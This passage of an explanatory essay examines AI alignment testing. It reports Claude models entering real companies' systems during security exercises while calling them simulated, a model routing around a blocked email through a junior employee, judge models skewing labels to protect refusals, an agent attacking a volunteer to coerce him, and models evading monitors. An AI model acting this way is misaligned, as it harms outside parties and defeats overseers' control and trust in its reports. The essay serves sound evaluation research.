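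The table does not rank the models fairly, because Lynch and colleagues adjusted the scenarios until they found failures and worked more with some models than with others. Twenty runs is also a small sample, so a model with no failures in 20 could still have a true failure rate of up to about 16%. Nobody can say how much the new training helped without comparing the same Claude models with and without it.

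The last column also misses a subtler case, because the scoring counted only leaks by the model itself. In one simulation, the company's systems blocked Claude Opus 4.5 from emailing outside auditors about the safety result. The model then gave the evidence to a hesitant junior employee, told her she would not be alone if she acted, and drafted the question that she posted where other companies' researchers could read it.

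In a further experiment, Lynch and colleagues had models judge 18 transcripts in which Claude had refused an instruction for ethical reasons, such as an order to help with mass surveillance. They asked only whether Claude had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was no. When the prompt said that a "no" would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the same transcripts when the prompt said that a "yes" would be used this way.

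A stricter definition of following instructions lowered Claude judges' error rates to between 6.7% and 23.3%, although several often refused to give a label. The researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models were likely to approve of, so the rates would probably be lower on ordinary material. This is still a serious problem for alignment training, because developers use models to filter examples and score answers. A judge that changes its labels to protect a value can keep a mistake in the training data as easily as a good principle.

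### What invented dilemmas can and cannot establish

In the Anthropic experiments, the dilemmas, the answers and the tests were all invented, and models wrote and judged most of them. A model can probably count blackmail attempts accurately, because it is fairly easy to tell whether an email contains a threat. A broad score for "misaligned behavior" depends much more on the judge's standard for good behavior. If that standard contains a mistake that also appears in Claude's training answers, the mistake will improve Claude's score.

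The most convincing result is that training the model on conversations in which an AI advises users reduced blackmail. These conversations looked very different from the tests, so the model could not have just memorized the right responses. It must have learned something more general, though that could include how to recognize an ethical test. In a separate experiment, suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognizing that it was being tested raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%.

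Anthropic's defenders can reasonably reply that nobody should wait for a model to blackmail real people before training it not to. A doctor needs records of real outcomes to learn which of two drugs saves more lives, but such records would be of little use in deciding what is right here, because almost everyone already agrees that an assistant should not blackmail an engineer. The answer gap is therefore close to zero, and a model can learn the right answer from an invented case as well as from a real one.

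That reply is weaker for dilemmas on which careful people disagree. Lynch and colleagues consider Claude's constitution ambiguous about the overstated safety result. Under the constitution, Claude should object when someone conceals serious risks, but should also choose the most cautious action available. If Anthropic resolves that conflict badly, writing more cases from the constitution will repeat the mistake. Watson for Oncology had the same problem with its small group of trainers.

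There have also been real incidents, though no catastrophes. Lynch and colleagues describe a case in which a volunteer rejected code that an AI agent had proposed for matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer to pressure him into reversing the decision. This incident shows that an AI agent can try to coerce someone outside a test, but not how common such behavior is.

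Records of ordinary use can help estimate how often a model misbehaves. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, warn that written test prompts can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognizable as tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes OpenAI's alternative, which takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and has a new model write the next reply. OpenAI analyzed about 1.3 million conversations this way. When the rate of a type of misbehavior later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations had predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Prompts chosen to be challenging had predicted it 54% of the time, little better than chance.

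Replaying past conversations gives much better evidence about everyday behavior than a honeypot test can, but it would probably miss a rare disaster. If a model did something catastrophic in one conversation out of 10 million, a sample of 1.3 million would have only about a 12% chance of including a case. Past conversations also contain few examples of jobs that companies have not yet given to AI. A replay covers only one reply, because the record shows how the user responded to the old model's answer, not the new model's.

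Anthropic could also use records of real requests for advice to improve its invented dilemmas. It could train a classifier to tell the two apart, as Ben-David and colleagues proposed, and the differences the classifier relied on would show Anthropic what to change. To find out whether the advice was good, Anthropic would need to ask some of those users weeks or months later what they did and how it turned out.

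## When models took real computers for a simulation

In 2026, several Claude models reached real computers belonging to outside organizations and treated them as part of an exercise. Developers who test models on invented situations worry about the opposite problem, that a model may notice the situations are invented.

### The incidents

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a security test and entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records and, on July 30, published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which reports three incidents in 141,006 test runs. In September, Anthropic published a longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth incident and described a wider search of about 481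 million transcripts that found nothing else as serious.

In each test, the model had to break into a fictional organization's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the exercises, the models did have access, and nobody had told them which systems were off limits.

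| Model | What it did | How it described the outside systems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered one company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Lost its target when the machine shut down, looked for another and entered an unrelated company's systems | A replica of the internet, until it recognized a real company and stopped |
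| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, in four separate runs, and copied user data | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally cut off its own target, tried eight times to give up, and entered an outside system | Part of the exercise |

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that two of the affected organizations had not noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them. They might never have found out without the search.

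Other developers had similar incidents. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had entered another company's systems during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

### How the models explained away the evidence

Mythos 5 noticed signs that it was on the real internet, and wrote that, if so, publishing the package would be a real attack and "NOT okay". Within a few sentences, though, it concluded that the internet was probably simulated, because it didn't recognize the certificates that secured its connections and took the date, 2026, as a sign that the scene was staged. Both the certificates and the date were genuine. A model's training text stops some time before its release, so the true date can look invented.

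Anthropic's researchers later showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs one at a time, without the rest of the run. These copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence as real in about 1% of its steps and as simulated in 72%, and had not considered the question in the rest. The gap was smaller for the internal research model, which had spent a long time testing whether the internet was real. It had classed 31% of its evidence as real, while a separate copy classed 66% that way.

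In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to have acted on a false belief. In September it withdrew that judgment and said it should not have based such strong claims on the models' own statements. It now considered the conduct misaligned in two ways. It said the models had shown biased reasoning by interpreting the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness by being willing to risk harm to finish a narrow task.

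Some of the support for this came from researchers pausing the Mythos 5 run at many points and asking the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after choosing its plan, the model answered that they might up to about 88% of the time. By the time it published the package, it almost never gave that answer, although the evidence for it had grown stronger. It was also about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when the researchers described its answer as a private note (27% versus 13%).

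In one exchange, the model estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When a researcher asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less. A model that always went ahead at 5% would attack a real target about once in 20 such decisions, so even an honest estimate of 5% would have been a reason to stop.

Opus 4.7 had a different fault. It hardly considered on its own whether it had permission to enter the real company's systems. When asked, it answered yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had given that permission, it admitted every time that it had none.

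Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task in any of the incidents. It also thinks such conduct is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked the model to attack anything.

### Making the setting look more real

The researchers also tested whether better evidence would have changed what the models did. They took a transcript from just before a harmful step, edited the latest output to look more real or more simulated, and had the model continue from there many times.

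With Mythos 5, the researchers did this when the model was about to commit to publishing the package. Given realistic evidence, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from 11%. But it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of them, the same as before. It changed course only when the researchers added a line plainly saying that the computer was live on the public internet. It then never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

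For Opus 4.7, which already knew that the company was real, permission mattered and realism did not.

| What the researchers added | Continuations in which Opus 4.7 engaged the real company's systems |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A direct message that access was prohibited | 0% |

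Even a clear instruction became less effective within a few turns. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were part of its task, it stopped in 90% of continuations if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% if it had taken three more turns since then.

The same method cast doubt on the most encouraging result from July, when Anthropic had pointed out that its newest model stopped after recognizing that a company was real. In replays from that moment, the research model stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop may have been luck. The model might have stopped later, but Anthropic is unsure how likely that was.

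A weakness of these experiments is that each continuation began partway through an existing transcript, so the model may partly have been continuing what it had already started. The experiments show how hard it was to change the model's course from that point, not how often a fresh run would have gone wrong.

### False instructions or habits from training?

The simplest explanation is that the models believed what Anthropic had told them. Security exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target does not prove that anything has gone wrong. Alternatively, long training in constructed settings may have taught the models to expect that nothing is real. Anthropic says that many of its training environments are simulations, and that its models may therefore tend to assume they are in one when unsure.

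Bayes' rule shows how strong such a habit could be. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 situations in training were simulated, and the model then sees a clue that is 50 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The chance that the setting is real is only 50 in 1,049, or about 5%. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise it to 71%. So the habit could explain why a model dismissed one or two clues. It could explain why a model dismissed hundreds only if the model also assumed that a good simulation would reproduce them all, in which case hardly any clue would count as evidence that the setting was real.

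The incidents don't show whether the false instruction or the training in simulations caused the mistake, because every model involved had been exposed to both. The pneumonia records also lacked a comparison group, since they contained no patients treated at home.

To test whether the false instruction or the habit was responsible, researchers could give one model the same mixed evidence under three prompts, one stating that it has no internet access, one that doesn't mention the subject, and one stating that the internet is live. If the false instruction was responsible, the model should mostly stop calling its surroundings simulated without it. If the habit was responsible, the model should often continue, perhaps even after reading that the internet is live. A more expensive experiment would train two copies of a model, varying only how often their training tasks involved real systems.

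The copies of Mythos 5 that judged 79% of the outputs to be real had the same training as the model in the incident. If that training had taught the model that nothing is ever real, the copies should have called most of the outputs simulated too. This suggests the mistake came from something in the run itself, such as the false instruction or the model's commitment to its plan. But the researchers asked the copies directly, and a model may judge more carefully when asked than in the middle of a task.

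A separate incident suggests that a model can misbehave without being given a false instruction. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorized actions. Anthropic planned to study those transcripts as well, and it would be valuable to know whether the model called that setting simulated.

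Anthropic also searched Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes. In about 0.025% of them, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it on the grounds that the setting was simulated. In one episode, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card. The setting was in fact simulated each time, and some of the tasks had no legitimate solution because of design errors. The behavior became rarer as training went on, so training does not seem to have rewarded it consistently. The 0.025% figure covers only bad acts excused this way, so it does not measure how often the model assumed its surroundings were simulated.

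Neither explanation accounts for all four incidents. Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real, and the early version of Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings simulated. Like the research model, both had a task they could not finish as intended. When the researchers replayed the research model's run with a way to quit without penalty, the model quit every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone. Pressure to complete the task may therefore have mattered as much as any belief about the setting.

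Invented training cases may also be part of the remedy. Anthropic built a few deliberately impossible training tasks that rewarded only stopping, but left them out of the released Mythos 5's training, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. It now calls leaving them out a mistake. A version trained with more tasks of this general kind had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, compared with 4 for the released model. Both scores came from simulated scenarios, so they cannot show how either version would behave on real systems.

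### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and it makes conduct in hypothetical cases a poorer guide to conduct in use. The rate of misbehavior in a test is

measured rate = a × (rate when the model suspects a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it does not)

where a is the share of cases in which it suspects one. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognizes 80% of tests, the measured rate is 2%. If it mistakes only 5% of real conversations for tests, the rate in use is 9.5%, almost five times as high.

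Believing that it is being tested can make a model behave better or worse. In the blackmail honeypot test, Claude behaved worse when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognizing a test. In the security exercises, assuming that nothing was real seems to have made harm more acceptable to the models. Developers therefore can't apply a standard correction to test results, because the error can go in either direction.

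When Anthropic tried to recreate the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly concluded that at least part of the setting was fake. Such runs cannot show what it would do if it thought that both the computers and the people were real.

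Measured rates of evaluation awareness have been high for some time. In 48% of samples in Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 reasoned about how its work would be graded. OpenAI says that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, describes more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

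Counts like these usually depend on what a model writes, so they miss any suspicion it does not write down. What a model writes can also be misleading. One of Anthropic's monitors, a model that reads transcripts for signs of sabotage or recklessness, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident because it accepted the argument that everything was simulated. It flagged about 50% when Mythos 5's reasoning was removed.

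### People in hypothetical and real dilemmas

People also act differently when they think a choice is real. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, showed 192 students two cages wired to a machine, one with a single mouse and the other with five. The experimenter said the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. There was no actual shock. Another 83 students only read about the situation and said whether they would press the button.

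Thirty-four percent of the students who read about the mouse dilemma said they would leave the five mice to be shocked, but only 16% of those who faced the cages did. All the students had also read ten other written dilemmas and rated how acceptable it was to sacrifice one to save several. These ratings predicted students' answers to the written mouse dilemma but not what students did in front of the cages.

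The lack of a link between students' answers to the dilemmas and their real choices is less certain than the difference between real and hypothetical choices. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) answered critics by calculating that their study had at least a 97% chance of detecting a link as strong as the one they had found for the written version. It could have missed a weaker one. The ten dilemmas also mostly concerned direct harm to people, and they asked students what was appropriate rather than what they would do.

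The students were not sure that the cages were real either. On average, they were 55% certain that no shock would come. Most still felt very uncomfortable, and excluding the most skeptical students did not change the results. The students took the choice seriously because there was a substantial chance of real harm, whereas Mythos 5 did not treat its 5% chance as a reason to do so.

Training a model on the written answers would have taught it to leave the five mice alone about twice as often as the students at the cages did. Neither figure shows which choice is right. The studies of clinicians' written answers also found gaps in different directions, so the mouse study can't predict how a different group would act.

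### Tests built from real use

One way around evaluation awareness is to test a model on situations that were real. OpenAI does this by replaying past conversations and having a new model write the next reply. According to *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026), GPT-5.2 judged 5.1% of replayed conversations to be tests, about the same as the 5.4% for live ones. It identified some conventional test sets as tests almost 100% of the time.

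The predictions were useful but rough. OpenAI forecast the rates of 20 kinds of unwanted behavior, and its typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If a behavior occurs 10 times in 100,000 messages, such a forecast would be about 15 or 7. The worst forecasts were off by a factor of about 10. The method cannot measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. It would have caught one new fault before release, in which a model used a web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search.

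Replaying work by AI agents is harder because a model connected to live systems could do real damage during the test. OpenAI instead had another model imitate the computer's responses, using 120,000 records of its employees' work with agents. At first, a model trying to tell the imitations from real runs was fooled 11.6% of the time. After OpenAI gave the imitating model the original files and examples of real responses, the figure rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

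Outside researchers cannot see OpenAI's records. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Bridging private deployment evidence and public AI evaluation*, argue that governments and independent groups also need realistic evidence. OpenAI therefore tried 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which would still be accurate enough to detect a large change.

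Past conversations contain few situations like the security incidents, which arose from an accidental setup error. Developers can turn such failures into tests afterward. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that misbehaved during internal use in ways that existing tests had missed. The company paused access and wrote new tests based on those failures. According to OpenAI, versions that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in real use. Anthropic has likewise added to its pre-release testing a misconfigured security exercise that has no permitted solution. Tests like these can stop a known failure from happening again, but only after it has already affected someone.
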